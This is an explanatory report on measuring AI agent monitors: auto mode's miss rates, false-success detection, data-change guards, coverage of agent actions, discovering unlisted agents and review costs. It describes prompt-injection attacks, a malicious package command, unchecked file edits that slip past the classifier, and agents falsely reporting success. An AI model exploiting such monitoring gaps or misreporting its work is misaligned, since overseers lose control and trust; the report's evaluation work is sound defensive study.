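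Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates, so the figures come from Anthropic's account. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents read, trying 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted these attacks and provides very little evidence of what auto mode adds.

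The attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time when its monitor, Auto-review, was switched on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a software package's instructions, which include a routine-looking command for downloading model files before running the tests. That command runs a second package, which steals the user's data. A monitor that judges the command by its wording and the user's request may have no reason to block it.

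### Detecting agents that falsely claim success

An agent can also do damage by reporting that it has done something it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and examines how well other models detect it.

The main data are 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, with software checking the database after each one. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures. In a second collection, coding agents used apps for payments, shopping and music. They reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failures in which they reported a result.

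Advani asked five language models to judge the customer service conversations, using several prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of what the agent should have done.

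A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. On the second collection, a similar classifier based on the order of the agent's calls to other software scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, but false successes also contain such messages. The classifier had learned from labelled examples that this wording can be a warning sign. When the agents wrote no closing message, the judges took a long series of calls as a sign of success, even if none of them had changed anything.

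When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's alarms were correct, compared with 58% of the judge's, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because nearly half of the judge's test conversations were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. At a base rate of 7%, a judge with the same error rates would be right in only about one alarm in nine.

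These results don't show that simple classifiers are better monitors in general. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The classifier also transfers poorly between kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. A company would need perhaps 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome before using the classifier in a new department. Where a false claim could be expensive, checking the database directly is better.

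### Guards that block actions because data has changed

Simpler safeguards also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and prepares to publish it, but the record changes before the agent acts. Publishing is still safe if a colleague has only added an audit note, but not if the data has since failed validation.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of checking for such changes just before the agent writes to a database. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the record involved has changed. A condition check looks only at the facts that make the action safe, such as whether the data has passed validation.

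All three checks blocked every dangerous change that the conditions covered. The global check also blocked 100% of the 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% and the condition check blocked none. Zheng and colleagues then tried five dangers that nobody had written a condition for, such as an approval that had expired. The condition check missed all five, while the other two each caught three. The condition check is therefore the best choice only when someone can list in advance everything that matters.

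The 80% depends on how the researchers designed the test. They made 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes to the record itself, and the version check blocked the action in all 1,280 cases. In a busier simulation, the version check's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the proportion of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. A company can't predict how often a version check will interrupt its work without knowing how often its own data changes.

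A version check also needs a reliable record of what the agent originally read. When the guard used the version number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote down the wrong number. The rate fell to zero when the surrounding software recorded the number itself.

Zheng and colleagues also cite a finding that "formal monitors" raise an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) reported this figure in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* after checking recordings of agents against five general rules written in formal logic. One rule requires approval before any deletion, and another requires confirmation before any payment.

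The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%) and 70.1% of successful attacks. However, the recordings never included approvals, so an agent could not comply with the rules. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words would have produced the same verdicts, and they attribute this to the recordings rather than to formal logic.

The rates also differed widely between types of task. In banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking involves moving money. In travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the overall false alarm rate too high for automatic blocking, though the alarms could help people decide which runs to review.

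The 29.3% counts whole runs, so it is not directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, which counts individual actions. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and a run contains 100 of them, the chance of at least one false block in that run is about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure may be lower. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, include a block, but that figure includes correct blocks.

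### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should ask how many harmful actions the supplier tested the monitor on, where they came from and who decided they were harmful. Estimating a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points takes roughly 220 harmful actions. The supplier should also explain what counts as a miss. As Apollo Research points out, a monitor might step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. A test that counts the delay as a miss will give the same monitor a higher miss rate.

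False alarms also need a definition. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists incomplete specifications as one of their causes. A monitor can apply its rules correctly and still stop legitimate work because nobody wrote down that the work was allowed.

If a supplier reports only precision, a buyer should also ask for the base rate in the test. With both error rates, the buyer can recalculate precision for the base rate expected at their own company. The buyer can estimate the false positive rate in a short trial, such as two weeks in which the monitor flags actions but doesn't block them. Nearly all of the actions will be harmless, so the share flagged will be close to the false positive rate.

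A trial like this won't reveal the miss rate, because at a base rate of one in 50,000, someone would have to review about 50,000 actions to find a single harmful one. A better method is to plant harmless imitations of harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. Each test should run several times, because a model may give different verdicts on the same action. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* concludes that even 20 repeats could show only that its main model changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time.

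Suppliers should give error rates at several thresholds, because the right threshold depends on the work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions an agent needs. RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11% but left more risk. The paper favours Haiku where interruptions would cause serious problems, and RoBERTa-large where the system only observes, so a mistaken refusal doesn't block any work.

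How good a monitor looks also depends on what the supplier compares it with. Auto mode did far better than tired testers, but a buyer may already have a fixed rule that blocks the same commands or a specialist who reviews the few actions that matter. Any comparison should also include the agent running with no monitor, because a model that resists nearly every attack will make almost any monitor look effective.

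A closed monitor is hard to test well independently. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026) had to test it inside Claude Code, where the researchers could score only the actions that the agent attempted. They used hidden instructions to make the agent propose each action. With one small change in method, putting the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, perhaps because it treated the message as permission.

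A buyer should also check which version the test covered. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, a combination few customers are likely to use. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model since its own test in March, so the 0.4% and 17% figures apply to an earlier version of auto mode.

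## Measuring coverage: which AI systems and which actions a monitor sees

Coverage is the share of AI systems, or of their actions, that a control can inspect. A monitor's error rates describe only the actions it checks. The monitor can't stop an agent that isn't connected to it, and even a connected agent may take actions that never reach the monitor. To estimate coverage, an organisation needs to know which AI systems are running and which of their actions cross an enforcement point.

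### How gaps in coverage reduce the harm caught

A simple formula combines coverage with a monitor's accuracy:

share of harm caught = coverage × (1 − false negative rate)

Coverage here means the share of harmful actions that the monitor checks, and the false negative rate applies only to those actions.

In the earlier example of an invented company, the monitor checked every action and had a 17% miss rate. Each day it stopped about eight of the ten harmful actions and wrongly blocked about 2,000 harmless ones. If it checked only 60% of each kind, it would stop about five of the ten harmful actions (0.6 × 0.83 = 0.498) and wrongly block about 1,200 harmless ones.

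The gap in coverage removes correct and false blocks in the same proportion, so precision stays at about 0.4%. The security team therefore can't tell from the monitor's alarms that 40% of the actions went unchecked, and might mistake the drop in false blocks for an improvement.

At 60% coverage, even a monitor that made no mistakes would stop only six of the ten harmful actions. At 90% coverage, a monitor with the same 17% miss rate as now would stop between seven and eight. A company in this position should probably connect more of its agents before it pays for a more accurate monitor.

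Two gaps that each look tolerable can reduce coverage to 60%. Suppose the company knows about the agents responsible for 80% of its harmful actions, and the monitor checks 75% of what those agents do. Coverage is then 80% × 75%, or 60%.

Harmful actions may also be harder to cover than harmless ones, for example because agents that nobody knows about are also unrestricted. If the monitor checked 60% of harmless actions but only 30% of harmful ones, it would still produce 1,200 false blocks a day but stop only two or three harmful actions. The share of all actions checked would then overstate the monitor's value.

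### Finding the agents that are running

Most organisations probably have an incomplete list of their AI systems. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor sells discovery tools and studied its own customers, so this is weak evidence. The same vendor found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developer environments, some of them missing from the central inventory.

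Companies' existing tools each find only some of these systems. A software inventory lists installed programs, so it can miss a home-made agent, which may be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer. A network filter can record a connection to an AI service, but not which program opened it. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint now recognises agents as they run, but only those on a list of named products, so it also misses home-made ones.

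A monitor can't easily identify an AI agent by its behaviour, although security software has long caught unknown malware that way. A typical agent keeps a connection open to an outside service and runs commands between messages, but so does a program that installs software packages, which a developer may run many times a day.

Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They imagine replacing the AI service that an agent contacts with some other web service, while leaving the processes, commands and timing unchanged. The result is an ordinary automation script, which they call the agent's behavioural twin. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script. To distinguish them, the detector also needs the identity of the service.

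The argument applies only to exact twins. Real agents may differ from real automation in subtler ways, such as the rhythm in which a model's text arrives or how soon a command follows it. A detector that measured these differences might do better using behaviour alone, but Canale and Soulis leave that to future work.

Their own program, Agent Detector, identifies the service from records that Windows already keeps. One record lists each open connection, the program that owns it, and the numerical address at the other end. Another lists the domain names that the laptop has recently looked up. By matching the two, Agent Detector can often find the domain name of the service a program is contacting, which it then compares with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Anthropic has addresses reserved for its own service, so Agent Detector can recognise connections to them without a domain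 name.

Agent Detector then checks whether the program has started a shell, a program that runs commands. If a program contacts a model and runs commands, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed products, settings files and traces of recent use. On the test laptop, Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence that Canale and Soulis distinguish, while a home-made Python agent left only the connection to a model and the shell.

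Canale and Soulis tested the program on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. Most of the synthetic agents sent harmless commands to a shell and contacted a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key, so no model chose their actions. The components were AI software that isn't an agent, such as a tool server running alone. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, and most of the others were ordinary developer tasks such as building a program. They repeated everything five times with ordinary user rights and five more times with administrator rights.

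With ordinary rights, Agent Detector found each of the 12 agents in most of the five runs and each of the three components in every run. It flagged none of the three twins, while two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of them.

The result for the twins follows almost directly from the design, because the twins contacted services that aren't in the catalogue. The score of 12 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis changed the program after earlier versions failed on the same bench. One version flagged a harmless workload, and the next missed all four agents whose AI service shares a delivery network with unrelated websites. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these cases no longer count as independent tests.

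Even without those changes, 12 agents would be a very small sample. With 12 agents drawn at random from those in real use, a detector that finds only 78% of agents would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. Canale and Soulis warn that the bench is too small to rank detectors. It is better suited to showing what each kind of evidence can reveal.

The most useful result for a security team is that a single scan can miss an agent that closes its connection between model calls, as many real agents do. One synthetic agent of this kind contacted its model every ten seconds, and a single scan found it only about one time in three. The bench ran three scans in each run, which would give roughly a 70% chance of finding the agent if the scans were independent.

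In normal use, Agent Detector scans after each logon and then once an hour. On the same assumption, eight hourly scans would have a 96% chance of finding an agent that stayed active all day. But if an employee uses an agent for only ten minutes, an hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of falling within that time, and the overall chance of detection is about 6%. Scanning every ten minutes would raise it to about one in three. Each scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so six scans an hour would still take less than a second in total.

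These estimates may be too high for some providers. In the bench tests, every scan came seconds after the agent started. Windows keeps the name of an AI service on a shared delivery network for only one to five minutes, and after that Agent Detector can't link an open connection to the service. But a commercial product leaves files behind, so a later scan may still find it. Canale and Soulis suggest that continuous logging of new programs and name lookups could catch short-lived agents, though they didn't test this.

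A laptop scanner also can't detect agents that run in a supplier's cloud, inside a virtual machine or on an employee's own phone. Agent Detector is designed to skip web browsers, because a company can govern chatbot websites through its proxy. An organisation therefore has to combine several sources to build its list.

The list may also go out of date faster than it used to, because agents can create tools that call a model themselves. Canale and Soulis express this as a simple model:

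next month's tools = this month's tools × (1 − share retired + share that are agents × new tools each agent creates) + tools that staff create

Suppose a company has 100 unapproved tools, 20 of them are agents, and each agent creates a new tool every two months. That adds ten tools a month without any employee deciding to build one. The total grows faster and faster if the company retires 5% of its tools a month, but eventually levels off if it retires 15%. To retire a tool deliberately, the company first has to find it. Nobody has measured how quickly agents create other agents, so this model can't predict how many agents a company will have.

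### Where a control can check an agent's actions

Once the company knows about an agent, it has to choose where to check the agent's actions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, such as calling a tool server over the network, starting another program on the same computer or passing work to a helper agent. It compares eight options for placing a control, including having none, and works out which paths each would cover.

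If the support employee's agent emails a summary of a customer's file through a tool server on the network, a gateway between the harness and that server can read the recipient and the full text. The gateway can't inspect a file that the harness writes directly to the laptop's disk, because that action never passes through it. A permission check inside the harness covers more kinds of request and can also take the rest of the session into account.

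A control in the operating system can cover nearly everything the agent does on the computer, but its records show much less about what each action means. For example, it might record the connection to the mail server but not what the email contained. It also records what every other program on the machine does, so someone has to pick out the agent's actions.

| Placement of the control | Paths it checks by design, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
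|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | The full request to the tool |
| The same gateway, with direct outside connections blocked | 1 | The full request to the tool |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct outside connections blocked | 3 | The full request to the tool |
| Permission checks in the harness | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Permission checks in the harness plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
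| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Input values only |
| Operating system | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes |

The counts exclude paths where the answer depends on how a company connects its components. If the company blocks direct outside connections, the firewall prevents one more path without any control having to evaluate it.

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks gives more detail about some actions but covers no new paths, and five of the 15 paths go through neither control. Combining harness checks with an operating-system control is more promising. The only path that the operating system clearly cannot cover is a tool that works entirely within the harness's own memory, and the harness can check that path.

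An operating-system control that covers 13 of the 15 paths could check more or less than 87% of what an agent does, because an agent may use some paths more than others. If a company's agents do nearly all their work through tool servers on the network, a gateway that covers that one path could check most of their actions. The list of paths is also partly a matter of judgement. Toyoda and colleagues developed it in discussions with AI models, and another team might divide the same activity into ten paths or twenty.

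To test their predictions, they ran a fixed script of 15 actions through a real harness, with no model involved, so that every run was the same. A separate sensor recorded what the operating system carried out, and they compared this record with the control's log. If an action was in the record but the log contained no decision about it, the control hadn't checked it. Before each run, they confirmed that the control refused a forbidden action, because a control that hasn't finished loading its policy would appear to have gaps.

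The permission checks in the harness covered all seven tool calls in the script but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly. The operating-system control, a program called ActPlane, checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and blocking one. It missed one network action and all seven tool calls.

ActPlane checked far fewer actions than its placement allows because a control inspects only the operations its developers wrote it to intercept. But the two controls covered almost entirely different actions, and together they would have checked 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions the researchers tried, so a company would need to test such a control on each kind of server it runs.

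The 15 scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so coverage of the other 11 is inferred from the designs, not measured. An action also counts as checked even if the monitor misjudges it. A monitor that read every action and allowed them all would have perfect coverage but stop nothing, so a buyer also needs its error rates.

Toyoda and colleagues classified several dozen products and research systems, and the largest group was gateways, which have the narrowest coverage. The method is useful even if these counts change. A buyer can ask a supplier which paths its product checks, then run a fixed list of harmless actions on a test machine and compare the product's log with the operating system's. Any action that appears only in the operating system's log shows a gap in the product's coverage. This test takes much less work than estimating a miss rate, because nobody has to perform harmful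 actions or judge what counts as harmful.

### Why auto mode missed 81% in one test and 17% in another

In an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, Ji and colleagues found that the classifier missed 81% of the agent's harmful actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This miss rate reflects both coverage and judgement. The agent attempted 142 harmful actions, and the classifier checked 91 of them, a coverage of 64%. It blocked 27 of those 91, or 30%, and so caught 19% of the total.

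Nearly all the unchecked actions were edits to files in the project folder, which don't go to the classifier. In this test, some of those files held the state of simulated live systems, so editing them could change those systems. Ji and colleagues emphasise that the agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to avoid the classifier.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from accidental overreach in real sessions rather than deliberately ambiguous requests. Without the results of the agent's lookups, the classifier often had little basis for deciding whether a job or file belonged to the user.

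The coverage formula can separate the two causes. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the harmful actions it checked, with coverage still at 64%, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%. If it had checked every action but judged no better, the miss rate would have been about 70%. Both causes mattered, but the difficult judgements mattered more. In the tasks about deleting branches, the classifier checked every action and still allowed 17 of the 22 harmful ones.

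Coverage was almost the same for harmless actions, at 62%. This supports the invented example's assumption of equal coverage, at least for this kind of work. The gap in coverage also spared users some interruptions, since the classifier blocked nearly a third of the harmless actions it checked.

The gap still exists in a later version of Claude Code that *Shall We Approve?* used in October 2026. It may be harmless in an ordinary software project, because a colleague will review the edits before anything runs. It matters more when the project folder contains settings files that take effect as soon as they are saved. A company can keep such files outside the folder, so that the classifier checks changes to them, or write a fixed rule that requires a person to approve those changes.

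Ji and colleagues tested one model, with one run for each request, on four kinds of simulated IT work, so the 81% is a poor prediction for any particular company. But the main set of runs cost only $16.09 in model usage and took just over six hours. A company with a few engineers to spare could build a similar test from its own systems and real requests from its staff.

### When varied attacks limit fixed-pattern monitors

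A monitor can inspect an action and still have no rule that applies to it. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) examines monitors that look for fixed sequences of tool calls. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if an agent looks up an account number and then schedules a transfer within five steps. These monitors are quick and predictable because they don't use a model to judge actions, but they recognise only the sequences on their list.

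If each rule recognises one sequence, a monitor with n rules can catch at most the attacks that follow the n most common sequences:

highest possible share of attacks caught = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the most common sequence, p₂ the share that follow the second most common, and so on. If 96 of 100 attacks follow the same sequence, one rule can catch all of those. If the 100 attacks are spread evenly over 50 sequences, eight rules can catch at most 16.

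Zhang derived eight rules from 847 recordings of attacks on agents running on GPT-4o mini, then used the same attacks against agents running on eight models. The attacks were prompt injections, mostly aimed at simulated banking tasks. Different models carried out the same malicious instruction through different sequences of tool calls, and the rules worked much better on some models than on others.

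| Model running the agent | Reported ceiling for eight rules | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

Part of the shortfall arose because Zhang switched off two of the eight rules, which had flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks. The rules were also derived from attacks on one model and fitted some of the other models badly.

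Writing new rules from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't increase the share of attacks the monitor caught. Zhang presents this as confirmation of the ceiling, but the ceiling can't fully explain it. The monitor caught 6% and the reported ceiling was 27%, so there was still room for better rules to help.

The 27% is doubtful as well. In the paper's breakdown of the attacks that the monitor missed on this model, 40% followed one of the seven most common sequences, which implies that eight rules could catch more than 27%. There is still good evidence that these attacks were varied, since the other 60% fitted no common sequence.

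The ceiling also applies only if rules are narrow. A rule that requires approval before any payment would cover every sequence that ends in one, whatever the earlier steps. But it would interrupt legitimate work more often, as Kekatos and colleagues found when they applied such general rules to banking tasks.

Zhang recommends that a company collect at least 50 attacks on its own agent before deploying fixed rules, and measure how varied they are using Shannon entropy. This is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the sequences, where p is the share of attacks that follow a given sequence. It is zero when every attack follows the same sequence and rises as the attacks become more varied. Zhang considers fixed rules suitable below 0.5 bits and recommends another kind of monitor above 2 bits. Across the eight models, higher entropy went with fewer attacks caught (a correlation of −0.87), but eight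 models and one main type of task are a small basis for general thresholds.

Entropy can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 70% of attacks follow one sequence and the other 30% are spread evenly over 100 sequences. The entropy is about 2.9 bits, well above the threshold for giving up on fixed rules, yet a single rule could catch 70% of the attacks. A company would do better to count how many of its sampled attacks follow the most common sequences. It should repeat the count when it changes the agent's model. An attacker who learns the rules can also deliberately vary the attack.

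When attacks are too varied for a list of sequences, Zhang recommends monitors that learn from examples, though the paper doesn't test any. Such a monitor can flag sequences that aren't on a list, but it has its own false alarms and misses. A company can also restrict the harmful step itself. If the agent's account has no permission to make transfers, any transfer it attempts will fail, whatever sequence led to it.

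## What monitoring costs in review time, delay and staff privacy

Connecting more agents to a monitor also produces more alarms, model calls and records of what employees do. If people have to read every alarm, review time is likely to be the largest burden, so a company should decide early which alarms need human review.

### When a person reviews every alarm

In the earlier example, the invented company's monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the work adds up quickly:

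2,000 × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

167 hours ÷ 8 hours per person = about 21 full-time reviewers

That is 21 people at work every day, before allowing for holidays and illness. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a US security analyst costs an employer $59 to $101 an hour including benefits, depending on seniority. At those rates, the reviews would cost about $9,900 to $16,800 a day. The monitor catches about eight harmful actions a day, so the company would pay for roughly 20 hours of review for each one.

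Those 20 hours of review may not prevent any harm. If the monitor has already blocked the action, the reviewer mostly releases legitimate work and finds out what the agent was trying to do. If the monitor only reports actions, the reviewer sees them after they have happened and can only limit the damage.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed five minutes. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security team of a large internet company and found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that pace, the invented company would need 42 to 83 reviewers. But those alerts concerned possible intrusions, which an analyst often has to trace back through several programs. Checking whether an employee asked for a deletion might take one minute, in which case about four reviewers would be enough.

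Even four would be a lot for many companies. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys security teams every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that a fully staffed team most commonly has two to ten people. Hiring more is also difficult. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), respondents cited a lack of skilled staff more often than any other operational challenge, although only 14% named it.

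### Letting the agent try again

Claude Code's auto mode avoids most of this work by returning a refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the task. If one false block in 50 still led to a question for the user, there would be 40 questions a day across the whole staff, taking a little over three hours in total at five minutes each. The user also knows what she asked for, so she can probably answer faster than a security analyst.

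The drawback is that the security team may never hear about the eight harmful attempts. The user has a deadline and may approve something that an analyst would have refused. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing a sample of the blocks. Reading 5% of them would take one person about eight hours a day, but a random sample of that size would include a harmful attempt only about once every two or three days. It would be better to review the blocks that matter most, such as attempted data theft or repeated blocks in one session.

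### Alerts that nobody reads

Security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle, but published counts vary widely. Casoria and colleagues cite roughly 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched suspicious activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

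Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts, since software filters out many alerts before anyone reads them. If the invented company's 2,000 alarms were added to the queue of a team used to 100 alerts, the queue would become 21 times as long.

In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. They found that little of the research on sorting alerts with AI tests it in real security centres. Estimates of the uninvestigated rate come mainly from vendors. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives an average of 28% and a median of 22%. A survey commissioned by Crogl, covered in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found a much higher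 rate. Prophet Security and Crogl both sell AI for security teams, so they benefit from a high figure.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach that affected more than six million people. According to ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the breach, but its understaffed security centre took 58 hours to respond appropriately, against a target of one hour. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* adds that Capita is understood to have had one analyst per shift. An AI monitor that only added alerts to the queue would not have helped such a team.

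A company can also use AI to investigate the alarms. Li and colleagues built a system that does this in under four minutes per alert, for less than $0.10 in model calls. If it could handle the invented company's 2,000 alarms a day, the model calls would cost less than $200 a day. People checked ten of its investigations a day, 980 in total, and judged more than 96% successful. But its predecessor at the same company had also had a high reported success rate, and a manual audit found the true rate was 64.7%, mainly because the tool wrote plausible reports that were wrong. The new system also investigates intrusions, which is a different task from deciding what a user authorised.

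Casoria and colleagues provide a formula for the time staff spend when AI helps them:

time with AI ÷ time without AI = accuracy × speed ratio + (1 − accuracy) × (1 + rework)

The speed ratio is the share of the usual time a task takes when the AI's answer is correct, including the time to check it. Rework is the additional time lost when the answer is wrong and someone has to start again. If the speed ratio is 0.7 and rework is 0.2, an AI that is right 90% of the time would cut the 167 hours to 125, so the company would need 16 reviewers instead of 21. At 60% accuracy, the company would need 19.

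The formula assumes that staff notice every wrong answer, which the audit of the older tool suggests is optimistic. Even with that assumption, most of the arrangements that Casoria and colleagues simulated lost money once the researchers included the cost of the technology and of introducing it. These results depend partly on the researchers' own estimates of how long each alert takes.

### Running the monitor

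AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If the invented company's monitor read 5,000 tokens for each of 500,000 daily actions, at $1 per million tokens (both the length and the price are invented), the checks would cost $2,500 a day. The cost rises as the monitor rereads more of a conversation, and the simplest way to save money is to send it fewer actions. If only 7.2% of actions needed a check, as in OpenAI's illustration of its sandboxed coding agent, the cost would fall to $180 a day.

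Anthropic says auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call. In August 2026 it stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and said it planned to do the same for enterprise and cloud customers. A company that builds its own monitor, or buys one that covers agents from several suppliers, still has to pay for the tokens its monitor uses.

Checking an action before it runs also delays the agent. If a task involved 100 checked actions, each quick check took one second, and 8.5% of the actions needed a further ten seconds of reasoning, the task would take about three minutes longer. A developer watching the screen would notice this delay, but it would hardly matter for a job that runs overnight. Manual approval can cause a much longer delay, because the agent waits until the user returns to the desk.

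Storage is cheap by comparison. If each record takes ten kilobytes, logging 500,000 actions a day requires five gigabytes daily, or about 1.8 terabytes a year. Searching the records and controlling who can read them will probably cost more than storing them, especially if the company uses a log-analysis product that charges by volume.

The monitor's policy also needs maintenance, because exceptions accumulate as outdated entries do in an allowlist. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of fixed rules for detecting attacks. When a rule causes too many false alarms, an analyst typically adds an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

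Many of those exclusions are presumably still justified, but an attacker can easily exploit some of them. Among the exclusions based on a file's location or name, a program with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% just by using the right filename. Exclusions lasted about as long whether or not the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the most important ones first.

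An AI monitor with a written policy could accumulate exceptions in the same way. A company can give each exception an owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. Lists of AI products also need upkeep. Canale and Soulis compare maintaining their catalogue of AI services to maintaining an antivirus database, because names, addresses and file locations change monthly.

### Productivity with auto mode

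But monitoring can save time if it replaces something slower. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, because developers who adopt a new feature early may already use agents more than their colleagues. If they were shipping 20% more pull requests than those colleagues before the switch, auto mode would account for an increase of only about 4% (1.25 ÷ 1.20 = 1.04). To isolate auto mode's effect, Anthropic would need to report the same developers' output before and after the switch, or assign auto mode at random. The number of pull requests also measures activity rather than finished software.

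The time saved also depends on how a developer worked before. Someone who used to approve every command gains time, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's figures. For developers who work that way, auto mode adds checks and refusals, so any benefit has to come from avoiding harm.

Anthropic cites Gusto's block rate, about 10% of sessions, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't support either part of that claim, because it doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false ones or measure how long anyone waited. In 1,000 sessions, 100 would contain a block. Developers would lose a little over three hours in total if each of those sessions delayed them by two minutes, but they might lose no time if the agent found another way by itself.

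Auto mode may also reduce maintenance. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic, no longer depends on hand-compiled lists of permitted commands. The evidence is one customer's experience, reported in Anthropic's own announcement, but the saving is plausible for a company whose developers need many different commands.

### Recording what employees type and do

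A monitor usually has to read what an employee wrote to decide whether an agent is doing what she wanted. If she asks a chatbot to help her word a request for sick leave, the record contains information about her health. If her agent summarises a customer's file, the record may also contain the customer's details. Even a record without text can be revealing. Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly scan for active AI tools builds up a timeline of when each person works with them.

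A company can often collect less. To keep customer data inside the company, a control can check the recipient's address without storing the employee's request. This check would allow an email to the wrong colleague, which a monitor that reads the request might catch. The company can also let a monitor read the request but keep only the verdict, the rule applied and the time. This protects the employee's privacy, but an investigator who later doubts the verdict will have less evidence to check.

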